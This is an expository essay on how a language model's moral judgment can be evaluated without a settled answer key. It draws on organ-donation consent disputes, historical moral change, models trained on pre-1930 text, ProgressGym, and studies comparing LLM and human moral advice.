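Courts have ruled on a form of presumed consent under which some American states let officials remove corneas from bodies in their custody if they knew of no objection. In *Georgia Lions Eye Bank v. Lavant* (1985), Georgia's supreme court reversed a trial court that had struck down the state's law. In *Brotherton v. Cleveland* (1991), a federal appeals court reversed the dismissal of a widow's claim in an Ohio case, ruling that she had a constitutionally protected interest in her husband's body. The higher courts would therefore have overruled a judge who sided with the family in the Georgia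 case but upheld one who did so in the Ohio case.

A final ruling defines what the law is until a later court or legislature changes it. US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that his court was infallible only because it was final. A low reversal rate shows that a judge is good at predicting what higher courts will decide. Those courts may still be wrong about what people owe one another, and often they are not trying to answer that question.

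Panels of ethicists address the moral question directly. They can catch a bad inference or an overlooked fact, as the retina specialists caught missed signs of disease. But the specialists could point to a spot in the photograph, while ethicists who disagree about presumed consent often agree on all the observable facts. A panel with Gill on it might well decide differently from one with Pierscionek, so an organizer who chooses the members may also determine the verdict.

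### Agreement after reflection

Some philosophers would rely on agreement only if people reached it carefully. John Rawls called the aim *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For the organ dispute, it would work roughly like this:

1. Write down the judgments that seem most secure, such as "A surgeon may not operate on a patient who has merely failed to object."
2. Look for principles that would explain them, such as "Silence is never consent."
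3. Find the conflicts. This principle would also condemn a chairman who asks for objections, hears none and declares a motion passed.
4. Revise whichever is less convincing, the principle or the judgment.
5. Continue until the judgments and principles fit together.

The process can remove mistakes that come from haste or from never comparing one's views. If people from very different traditions did this separately and reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be good evidence for it, because a bias of one tradition would be a poor explanation for the agreement. But if everyone starts with the same mistaken judgment, they may all keep it and fit their principles around it. People who start with different judgments may also reach different but equally coherent views. In step 4, for example, one person might decide that the chairman's meeting is a special case, and another that silence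 can be consent after all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a version for machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which set out what a very powerful AI should aim for. According to LessWrong's summary, the AI would predict what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer to the people we wished to be, and would look for wishes on which we converge. This idea is appealing because it would not make today's moral mistakes permanent.

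This may or may not be a sensible goal for an AI. According to an older LessWrong page, Yudkowsky considered it obsolete almost as soon as it was published. The proposal has a basic flaw as a check on a model's moral judgment, because nobody can observe what idealized people would want. The verdict would have to be a prediction, possibly made by the model being tested. TD-Gammon's rollouts had a similar weakness, but the dice and the rules still determined who won each game.

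The idealized people might not agree with each other, either. In a comment quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky explains that he did not mean "coherent" as a promise that they would. The AI should act only on the parts that cohere, and it should keep the options open where reflection could lead to several different conclusions. That is a cautious rule for a powerful machine, but the most contested questions might get no verdict.

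### Consistency

Both sides can agree beforehand to test their judgments for contradictions, and the test gives a result at once. The organ dispute contains a contradiction between three claims, each of which many people find plausible:

- Doctors may take a person's organs only with that person's consent.
- Saying nothing is not consent.
- Doctors may take organs from people who said nothing.

Anyone who believes all three claims has made a mistake, but the contradiction doesn't show which one to drop. An opponent of opt-out drops the third. The philosopher Ben Saunders drops the second, arguing that under certain conditions silence is a way of consenting. Gill drops the first, because he thinks a policy can respect autonomy without actual consent. *Opt-out and consent* (MacKay, 2015) rejects both Gill's and Saunders' arguments but allows that other considerations might outweigh the lack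 of consent. Each of these positions is consistent, so testing for consistency can't show which is right.

Facts can sometimes make one of the ways out less attractive. Williams and Manson note that a person who objects to donation might stay silent because they don't know the law, don't understand how to refuse, or never get around to refusing. Other silent people have no preference. If surveys found that most silent people had never heard of the opt-out law, Saunders' position would be hard to apply to them. It could still be right about countries where everyone knows the law.

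Comparisons with other practices work similarly. *Presumed consent for organ preservation in uncontrolled donation after cardiac death* points out that we don't presume consent for wills and contracts when none was given. A supporter of opt-out organ donation has to accept the same rule for organs or name a relevant difference, such as the lives at stake. Clever people can nearly always name a difference, but whether it is relevant is another moral question.

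Some views that seem contradictory are also compatible. *Recovery of transplantable organs after cardiac or circulatory death* cites polls in which 69% of Americans said they were likely to allow donation of their own organs and, in a separate survey, 57% opposed presumed consent. A person can hold both views if they want to donate but also want to be asked first.

### What each candidate can settle

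Here is how the candidates do on the six questions from the bridge example:

| Candidate | Independent of both sides? | Accepted beforehand? | Covers the disputed cases? | Arrives in time? | Can it be gamed? | Defines success or indicates it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Mostly | Only by people who think welfare is what matters | Where someone can measure it | Usually years | Through the choice of measure | Defines it for utilitarians, indicates it for others |
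| Later endorsement | Often not, since the decision can shape the person | Rarely | Not the dead, nor the path not taken | Years | Through the question, or by shaping the person | Indicates |
| Experiments in living | Partly | Rarely | Ways of living more than duties to others | Years or decades | By explaining failures away | Indicates |
| Appeals and panels | No | Appeals yes, panels sometimes | Almost any case | Months or years | Through the choice of members | Appeals define the law, and both at most indicate what is right |
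| Agreement after reflection | Only if people start from different places | By some philosophers | Only where people converge | Perhaps never | Through the choice of people or ideal conditions | Disputed |
| Consistency | Yes | Usually | Only judgments that conflict | At once | By inventing distinctions | Indicates an error somewhere |

Measurements of well-being and the factual results of an experiment in living can settle the factual part of a dispute, but they can't favor one side on the moral part without a prior moral premise. A consistency test needs only a minimal premise, but several positions can pass it. Later endorsement, appeals, panels and agreement after reflection are still human judgment, made later or under better conditions. They may well be better than the first judgment, but someone who doubts the first has no independent way to confirm the second. Changes in moral opinion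 over centuries might seem to avoid this problem because they involve so many people over so long a time.

In the organ dispute, researchers could find out how many transplants an opt-out system produces, how many of the people who stayed silent would have refused, and how many knew they could. With those numbers, Gill and an opponent might find that they had disagreed mainly about the facts. Any remaining disagreement would be about how bad it is to take an organ from someone who would have refused, compared with burying one that its owner wanted to donate.

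## Using historical moral change as a delayed verdict

Around 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that sex between men harmed nobody and that the law should not punish it. England was still hanging men for it, and Bentham never published the essay. A few years later he wrote that how we treat animals should depend on whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. Most people in Britain now agree with him on both points.

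If later generations' settled views show who judged well, Bentham judged better than his contemporaries, much as AlphaGo judged better than the commentators who thought move 37 was a mistake. An evaluator could then test a model by checking whether opinion later moves toward its unpopular moral judgments. The test would take decades, but its result would favor one side of a moral disagreement, which a consistency test can't do.

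### Why later opinion might be better

*A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) gives a reason to trust later moral views over earlier ones. Over the past few centuries, people in very different societies have turned against slavery, torture, conquest and the exclusion of women from politics. Huemer groups these changes under a broad liberalism, which holds that people are moral equals, deserve respect and should not suffer needless violence. Huemer argues that it would be a large coincidence if separate local causes had shifted views on so many issues in the same direction for so long. A slow growth in moral knowledge would explain the trend, just as better evidence explains why astronomers in Japan, Egypt and France agree about the age of the earth.

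Huemer also explains how a society with badly mistaken views could improve. At any time, some people are a little less biased than their neighbors and notice some of the errors, though their views rarely differ much from those around them. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once most people accepted his position, later reformers could argue for tolerating atheists too.

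A person can trust later opinion without believing that people discover moral facts. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher describes progress as solving problems, which people do best in well-informed discussions that include everyone affected. In *Is Evolved Human Nature an Obstacle to Moral Progress?* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people care mostly about their own group when they feel threatened by outsiders, and extend their concern when life becomes safer. They are responding to "evoconservatives", who think evolution has left little room for such change. On their account, later generations tend to judge better if they live more safely, and a new war or epidemic could reverse the gain.

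### What emancipation settled

Britain's abolition of slavery is the standard example. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how, within a few years, campaigners flooded Parliament with petitions and organized a boycott of slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. Some people in the trade also changed their minds. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that John Newton, a devout man, had no scruples about captaining slave ships at the time. He came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade.

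Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats emancipation as a society-wide experiment in living and asks what people thought it was testing. Defenders of slavery had made testable predictions that freed people would not work without compulsion and that mass violence would follow. The violence did not follow in the British colonies. But Jamaica's sugar output roughly halved after 1838, when the last forced labor ended and many freed people left the estates to farm their own plots. In Barbados, which had little spare land, output held up.

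These results showed that a colony could function without slavery, and they partly confirmed the planters' forecast about sugar. They did not settle whether a smaller sugar crop counted against emancipation. A planter could call the fall a failure, while a family with its own plot could see it as proof that it was free to refuse plantation work. Anderson argues that freed people's disputes over the terms of their labor were critical in shaping how others understood freedom. She also argues that people are more likely to correct a shared moral bias when everyone affected helps to design and interpret the experiment. That is a good reason to prefer the later judgment, but it rests on who took part in the argument and very little on the sugar figures. Few opponents of slavery today would change their minds if output had halved in Barbados too.

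The spread of abolition is also weaker evidence than the number of countries suggests. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown argues that although enslaved people often rebelled, a lasting campaign against slavery arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces its timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. The British Navy then suppressed the slave trade by force for decades. If most countries abolished slavery under the influence of one movement, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to nearly two hundred independent ones, just as followers who adopt a guru's opinion add no evidence for it.

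A discovery can be correct even if people make it only once. Anyone could check Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, so nobody had to discover it a second time. Other countries adopted abolition, but they had no comparable way to confirm that it was right.

### Explaining the trend without moral truth

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, accepts that many societies have become more liberal but denies that moral truth had anything to do with it. Most people dislike being enslaved, bullied or attacked, so they demand protection when they gain enough power. One group's success then encourages another. In 1780 an enslaved woman known as Bett heard a public reading of Massachusetts's new constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal, and she sued for her freedom and won.

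The second part of Cofnas's explanation is that governments get better at preventing violence as societies grow richer, and that people who rarely see violence become more sensitive to it and feel more empathy for others. Cofnas holds that empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors raise their young and cooperate, whether or not there are moral facts for it to detect.

Some apparent moral progress may not involve a change in values. The murder rate in the United States fell by about half after the 1990s, but Americans already disapproved of murder before then. Cofnas also disputes the length of the trend, arguing that modern liberalism is partly a return to older norms, since nomadic hunter-gatherers treat the men of their own group as near equals and steep hierarchies came with farming.

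If the trend was 80% likely under both Huemer's explanation and Cofnas's, then observing it gives no reason to prefer either. Cofnas concludes that convergence alone supports neither side. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, goes further, arguing that the historical record fits better if there are no moral truths independent of people's minds. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, defends the idea of moral progress but explains it by cultural evolution and rejects Huemer's kind of explanation.

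Huemer's supporters can partly reply that animals can't protest or vote, yet people in many countries have become more concerned about them, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation. Cofnas would attribute this concern to empathy, but empathy might be how people notice that suffering matters. Eyesight, like empathy, evolved because it helped animals survive, and it is usually accurate. But as McGrath pointed out, people can't test a moral sense the way they can test their eyesight.

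If Cofnas's account is right, the fact that a view came later and won is not by itself a reason to believe it, though the account doesn't show that the later view is wrong.

### Picking the examples afterwards

A person can call Bentham ahead of his time only if they already believe that later moral changes were improvements. A reader commenting on Holden Karnofsky's essay *Future-proof ethics* points out that a conservative Christian from centuries ago might find today's society very sinful. That person would see the same history as a decline.

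People also remember the judgments that turned out well. Bentham's full record is more mixed. He defended torture in rare cases, and he proposed that a private company confine beggars in workhouses and make them work. He also saw nothing wrong with killing animals for food, which people still disagree about. Counting only his two famous successes would overstate how good his judgment was, just as counting move 37 but not the mistake at move 79 would overstate how well AlphaGo played.

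Bentham also helped form the opinion that now favors him. Campaigners for animals have quoted his remark about suffering for two centuries, so their agreement is not independent evidence that he was right. His essay on homosexuality is a better case because it is unlikely to have influenced later opinion in the same way. England and Wales stopped punishing private sex between adult men in 1967, and few people had read the essay before it was first published in full in 1978.

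An evaluator can reduce the selection problem by taking disputes from a list made before the outcomes were known, and by scoring a writer's whole output. The later view may also rest partly on better facts. Some defenders of slavery claimed that Africans were incapable of governing themselves, a false claim that can be checked without taking a moral side.

### Reversals and the choice of date

By the 1920s many educated reformers regarded eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who had children, as a duty to future generations. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization by eight votes to one, and American states eventually sterilized more than 60,000 people. An evaluator who relied on educated opinion in 1927 would probably have judged Francis Galton, who founded the movement, to be ahead of his time, and marked down the writer G. K. Chesterton, who had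 published a book against eugenics in 1922.

Bentham's essay would also have failed this test on some dates. In 1885, a century after he wrote it, Parliament broadened the law to punish any "gross indecency" between men.

Huemer says it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism. Eugenics is a counterexample, at least for a few decades. A defender could answer that people soon corrected the mistake, while the rejection of slavery has lasted much longer and reached every country. But if evaluators respond to every reversal by waiting longer, they will never reach a verdict. They should fix a rule beforehand, for example that a question counts as settled only after large majorities in most countries have agreed for a hundred years. Such a rule would protect against passing enthusiasms but would leave most questions without a verdict.

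Moral change has not ended, as Huemer accepts. Williams, in *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, points out that the Romans thought themselves civilized for abolishing human sacrifice while they still crucified people and kept slaves.

Present moral opinion could be used to rank past moralists correctly even if their judgments were more accurate, as the chess engine Crafty could be used to rank players stronger than itself. This would work if present opinion is right more than half the time and its errors are independent of the moralists' errors. Nobody can check whether it is right that often on contested questions, and independence is doubtful wherever the moralists influenced the people now judging them.

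### Guessing what later generations will condemn

Some writers use past moral change to look for today's mistakes. In *Future-proof ethics*, Karnofsky (2022) asks how people could make decisions that will look better in hindsight than conventional wisdom does. He examines a combination of utilitarianism and sentientism, the view that anything able to feel pleasure or suffering matters morally. He links this approach to giving more weight to future generations and animals, perhaps even insects.

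In a 2010 Washington Post article, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah suggested three signs that people will later condemn a practice. The first is that people have already heard the arguments against it (quoted in Oxfam's *What will future generations condemn us for*). The other two are that its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral arguments, and that its supporters avoid learning uncomfortable facts (The Root, *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*). One of his candidates is factory farming, and he says that people who eat factory-farmed meat rarely offer a moral justification for it (reproduced in *What will future generations condemn us for?*, 2010).

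Appiah illustrates the signs with slavery, which people did come to condemn. To learn how well the signs predict condemnation, a researcher would also need practices that showed them and survived. Drinking alcohol may be one. By 1900 Americans had heard the case against it for decades, drinkers appealed to custom and human nature, and many preferred not to think about what drunkenness did to families. The country banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933. The signs may still be useful for finding practices worth examining, even if they are poor evidence that a practice is wrong.

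Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our society is probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing it, because most other societies have done so and because there are many ways to go wrong. If there were 20 possible moral disasters, each with an independent 5% chance of being real, the chance of at least one would be 64%. If all 20 depended on the same doubtful premise, that chance could be as low as 5%. Williams's arguments are reasons to keep looking for mistakes, but they don't identify any particular one.

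### A test with a cutoff year

Karnofsky's and Appiah's methods have to wait for future opinion, but an evaluator could test a model on changes that have already happened. The model would have to know nothing about them. The test could work like this:

1. Train a model from scratch on text published before a cutoff year, such as 1930.
2. Take the disputes from a list that nobody chose with the outcomes in mind, such as all the moral questions in the first ten years of opinion polling.
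3. Decide whose later opinion counts, on what date, and how large a majority makes a question settled.
4. Ask the model what is right, many times and in several wordings, and record its most common answer.
5. Score it separately on disputes where the old majority view later lost and on those where it survived. A model that objected to everything would do well on the first group and badly on the second.
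6. Compare it with simple rules and with people who wrote before the cutoff.

The choice of disputes in step 2 matters a great deal. Suppose the simple rule is to support any cause that claims to widen moral concern. In this invented example, an evaluator scores the rule and a model on ten causes that succeeded and ten that people later rejected:

| Causes | Number | Rule agrees with later opinion | Model agrees with later opinion |
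|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered successes, such as votes for women | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Causes later rejected, such as compulsory sterilization | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 20 | 10 (50%) | 15 (75%) |

The model appears no better than a rule that takes no thought to apply when both are tested only on hand-picked successes, but the rule does no better than a coin toss on the full list, which includes rejected causes. It fails on those causes because their supporters also claimed to be widening moral concern, to future generations in the case of sterilization and to drinkers' families in the case of Prohibition.

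The evaluator should write down what the rule implies for each cause using only arguments from before the cutoff. For example, someone who knows how eugenics ended might object that it narrowed concern by ignoring the people whom doctors sterilized. That may well be true, but this objection uses hindsight to determine what the rule recommends.

The total score also depends on what share of the causes succeeded. With 80 successful and 20 rejected causes, the same rule would score 74%. This is another reason to use a list compiled for some other purpose.

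### Models trained on old text

Researchers now have models that could be tested this way. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) published before the end of 1930. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's answers call a second world war unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which covers models trained on Polish text from before 1918, also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. With a series of cutoffs, an evaluator could check whether a model's moral answers only follow the opinion of the latest texts in its training data.

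Keeping later knowledge out of a historical language model is difficult. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, report that Talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff, can name the US president of 1936. Later knowledge can enter through the modern notes that libraries add to scanned books, or through the modern models that developers often use to teach a historical model to answer questions. For their own model, TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues removed as many modern additions as they could. They also taught it to answer questions using example answers made almost entirely of words from pre-1913 documents.

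They then measured the models' surprise on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise is the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a description, and it is higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability. The historical models' surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly level.

Asking a modern model to pretend it is 1930 is not a substitute, because its answers can still draw on training data about later events. Retraining a modern model on old text has a similar weakness. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tried this with passages from 1905–1914 on subjects that people now understand very differently, including some affected by changing attitudes to race.

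The historical models are also weak reasoners. On easy multiple-choice science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43% and Talkie 56%, compared with 77% for a small modern model. A poor score on the moral test could therefore come from weak reasoning in general, or from unfamiliarity with modern wording.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) nearly assembled the materials for such a test, though for a different purpose. From about 420 survey questions, they chose 12 on moral issues that were contested both in 1930 and today, and had Talkie complete a sentence about each. Then 240 people tried to predict the answers of either Talkie or a modern model. Those who predicted Talkie's answers lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. The rating barely changed among those who predicted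 the modern model's answers.

The experiment measured how people see the past and did not score Talkie against later opinion. Three of Talkie's published answers show how hard that would be. Talkie called interracial marriage "unsuccessful" because, it said, racial differences prevent harmony. Nearly all Americans now approve of interracial marriage, so this answer would be marked wrong. Talkie also called the death penalty and spanking children justifiable. About half of Americans still support the death penalty, while every country in the European Union has abolished it. Sweden banned spanking in 1979, but many American parents still do it. The score on these two questions would depend on whose later opinion the evaluator chose.

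Yakura and colleagues also warn against treating Talkie as a typical person of 1930. It learned from what people published and libraries preserved, which leaves out most of what poor and marginalized people thought. If those people were more often right about their own treatment, the model had less chance to learn from them.

### What ProgressGym measures

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for whether AI systems can keep up with changing values or anticipate them. They collected text from 1221 to 2022 and further trained two versions of Llama 3 on the text of each of nine centuries, producing 18 models that stand in for the people of their time. They asked models thousands of moral questions and condensed each model's answers into 19 numbers to measure how close two models' values are.

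There are three challenges:

- In PG-Follow, an AI system sees the preferences of one century after another and has to match each as it comes.
- In PG-Predict, it sees the same preferences but scores more for being close to the values of later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, the system's answers also influence the simulated people, and the score depends on how close those people come to later values.

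One way to predict moral change is to assume that a trend will continue. If support for an answer rose from 30% to 40% in the last century, extrapolation gives 50% for the next century and 60% for the one after. This approach had mixed results on PG-Predict. With one common training method, following the current century scored 31.7, slightly above every extrapolation method. With another, the best extrapolation method scored 29.5, while the best method that followed the current century scored 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

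The stand-ins are a serious weakness. Llama 3 had already been trained on a great deal of modern text, so its thirteenth-century version retains some later ideas, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Qiu and colleagues also avoid assuming which direction moral progress takes, so PG-Predict rewards closeness to later values whatever those values are. For example, if the data had ended in 1930, a system would have gained points for favoring eugenics.

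### Moral insight or a forecast of opinion

A high score on any of these tests would show that a model's answers matched later opinion. The model might have predicted that opinion from which groups were gaining wealth and votes. A racist in 1930 could have correctly forecast that most people would come to accept racial equality while hating the idea himself.

An evaluator can partly separate moral judgment from forecasting by asking the model both what is right and what most people will think in ninety years. The second answer is a forecast that later polls can check. If the model often says that a practice is wrong but that people will go on approving of it, its moral answers are not just forecasts of opinion, though later opinion still can't show whether they are correct.

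Treating the score as a measure of moral insight requires an estimate of how often later opinion is right. Suppose a model agrees with later opinion on 80% of yes-or-no disputes. If later opinion is right on 90% of them, the model is right on between 70% and 90%. If later opinion is right on only 60%, the model could be right on as few as 40%. People who accept Huemer's argument will prefer the 90% estimate, but those who accept Cofnas's have no reason to. In Go, professionals' later opinion of AlphaGo's moves was only part of the evidence, because the rules also determined who won.

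Judging today's models by future moral opinion would add another problem, because people who talk to an AI system may adopt its values. This problem is the reason for PG-Coevolve. If a widely used model condemns a practice and most people agree thirty years later, the model may have helped cause that agreement. An evaluator could try to prevent this by sealing the answers of a model that nobody else uses, but other models with similar training might still be giving the public the same answers.

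## What can be shown about a model's moral judgment without a verdict

Someone deciding today whether to take a model's moral advice cannot wait ninety years to compare it with later opinion. Researchers have already compared models with people on moral tasks, and several have reported that the models did as well or better. The value of those reports depends on the reference standard they used.

### Agreement with recorded answers

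In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowdworkers or experts.

In a 2022 experiment described in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), Albrecht and colleagues found that models with "superhuman" scores on moral datasets also made basic moral mistakes that people rarely make. The experimenters could flip a model's verdict by rewording a question without changing its moral content.

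Like the order of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's scenarios, such a change in wording doesn't affect what is right. If a model's verdict flips, we therefore know it made a mistake, even without an answer key. The high scores showed only that the models usually matched the recorded answers when the questions had their original wording.

A model can match recorded answers only by predicting what people say, including their mistakes. Kilov and colleagues compare this to a program that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematics questions, including the wrong answers of people who believe that division always makes a number smaller.

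Combining many people's answers can create a further problem. Take the three claims from the organ dispute that cannot all be true, and suppose that a panel consists of an opponent of opt-out, Saunders and Gill:

| Claim | Opponent | Saunders | Gill | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors may take organs only with consent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saying nothing is not consent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
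| Doctors may take organs from people who said nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the three claims, which cannot all be true. A model that matched the majority's answers perfectly would therefore give inconsistent answers. Snoswell and colleagues give this risk as one reason not to treat combined opinions as moral ground truth.

### Approval by readers

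In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues published a comparison of advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated the model's advice on 50 dilemmas as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equal in nuance.

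The reference standard here was the raters' approval. A rating of "morally correct" means that the rater thinks the answer is correct, and the paper's title accordingly describes the model as rivaling an ethicist only in "perceived" moral expertise. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that people who read quickly might reject an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time.

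Readers' ratings may also reflect how a moral evaluation is written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which were which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to its style.

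Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed part of both objections. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style, and their raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Ratings of GPT-4's and Appiah's advice on a seven-point scale of usefulness did not differ significantly. When raters had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, a preference that could easily be due to chance.

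This is fairly good evidence that readers find GPT-4's advice about as useful as a respected columnist's. But approval also depends on things unrelated to whether the advice is right. In a second experiment, two groups saw the same advice. People who knew who had written each piece chose the human expert 53.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those who did not know.

### Detection of moral language

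*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested whether models can tell which moral values a text expresses. For example, "Marriage is sacred and should be protected from secular corruption" expresses the value of sanctity. A reader can recognize that value whether they think the statement is wise or foolish, so doing well on this task doesn't show that a model can judge right and wrong.

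Skorski and Landowska used more than 250,000 labels that nearly 700 people had given to over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. Because the labelers often disagreed, their statistical method estimates each text's true category and each labeler's error rates together, giving more weight to labelers whose answers fit the overall pattern. They added each language model as one more labeler and found that the models typically ranked in the top quarter.

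On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content and people missed 52.7%. The models wrongly flagged 16.1% of the texts without it, compared with 10.1% for people. Skorski and Landowska rank judges by balanced accuracy, which gives the two error rates equal weight, but people can make fewer total mistakes when moral content is rare. If 100 of 1,000 texts express a certain value, the average model misses 19 and wrongly flags 145 others, for 164 mistakes. The average person misses 53 and wrongly flags 91, for 144.

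The estimated answers are also not independent of the model. The news collection had only about 1.3 human labels per text, so the model's own label was a large part of the evidence for the answers it was scored against. Skorski and Landowska also asked an outside expert to review posts in which the model had found more moral content than people had, and the expert mostly agreed with the model. This supports the claim that people miss moral content, but the review, like the ImageNet panel's, left out the cases where the model and the people agreed.

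### Measuring scatter without the right answer

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein compare judgments to shots at a target. Someone who looks at the back of the target can't see the bull's-eye, but can still see whether the holes are close together. In the same way, an evaluator can measure the noise in a model's moral judgments without knowing the right answers.

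Suppose an evaluator asks how wrong it is, from 0 to 100, to break a promise to a friend in order to finish some work. The evaluator puts the question in five wordings. The model answers 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62, and a person answers 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The average squared error of each judge is

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the distance from the judge's average to the right answer. Noise² is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average, which is 2 for the model and 200 for the person. The evaluator can calculate both noise figures at once, but the total error depends on a number nobody has:

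| If the right answer is | Model's error | Person's error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 100 + 200 = 300 |
| 50 | 100 + 2 = 102 | 0 + 200 = 200 |
| 40 | 400 + 2 = 402 | 100 + 200 = 300 |
| 20 | 1,600 + 2 = 1,602 | 900 + 200 = 1,100 |

The model judges better than the person if the right answer is above about 45, and worse if it is below. Even without knowing the right answer, the evaluator can say that averaging the person's five replies would reduce the person's error by 200 in every row.

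A model's contradictions on yes-or-no questions show the minimum number of mistakes it has made. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* cites a 2024 study in which leading models gave the same answer to different versions of a dilemma only 60–80% of the time. If each dilemma has one right answer, one answer in every conflicting pair is wrong, so 70% agreement means that at least 15% of the answers are wrong. But the study used dilemmas in which both options were defensible, so switching between them may not be a mistake.

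MINT Lab also describes a comparison of models on more than 10,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Llama 2 blamed the person asking in 79.2% of cases, and Claude Haiku cleared that person in 86.9%. They must therefore have contradicted each other in at least 66% of cases. Each time they did, one of them was wrong, so at least one model must have been wrong in at least 33% of all cases, though the figures don't show which.

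Measuring noise doesn't reveal bias. If everyone agrees that some detail in a question is irrelevant, such as a person's race, an evaluator can catch that particular bias by changing only that detail and checking whether the model's answer changes. Freedom from known biases is a useful substitute standard, but a model that meets it may still have biases that nobody has recognized.

### Facts and missing information

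Evaluators can also score the factual claims in a model's moral advice. If a model supports opt-out organ donation on the grounds that it would raise deceased donation by a quarter, an evaluator can compare that figure with the much smaller and uncertain increase that Güntürkün and colleagues found. Advice that depends on the larger figure loses much of its support.

A good adviser also notices when a fact is missing. If someone asks whether to take away their elderly father's car keys, the adviser should first ask how well he drives. Snoswell and colleagues found only three papers that tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information.

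### Testing competence in place of verdicts

A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Julia Haas and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed testing models for moral competence rather than moral performance. Moral performance is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence is producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that talk of moral expertise in AI assumes an ability for which there are no tests yet.

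The main obstacle is what they call the facsimile problem. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains it, an evaluator has difficulty telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. A model may have seen both the standard test questions and the published discussions of them. Haas and colleagues' proposals suggest a test like this:

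1. Write scenarios that the model is unlikely to have seen, including ones that invite a familiar but wrong answer.
2. Change a detail that matters morally. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, for example, but less so when the lie protects a surprise party.
3. Change a detail that does not matter, such as whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.
4. Repeat the questions in other wordings and formats, since models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

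A competent model should change its answer at step 2 when the detail is important enough, and keep it at steps 3 and 4. The evaluator must still decide which details matter, which is easy for the day of the week but not, say, for a dead person's silence. Haas and colleagues also recognize that moral norms vary between cultures, and suggest an international effort to develop tests for these different norms.

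Snoswell and colleagues propose assessing models by four marks of a reasonable agent instead of by whether their answers are right. Such an agent's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can give adequate reasons for them, it treats morally similar cases alike, and its mistakes are reasonable. People can cooperate with it because they can predict how it will respond to moral reasons. Of the 69 papers surveyed, 28 measured consistency, but none checked whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict.

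Someone has to set the acceptable range, and it can exclude moral judgments that are better than those of the people who set it. In 1785, most English judges would have put Bentham's defense of sex between men outside the range.

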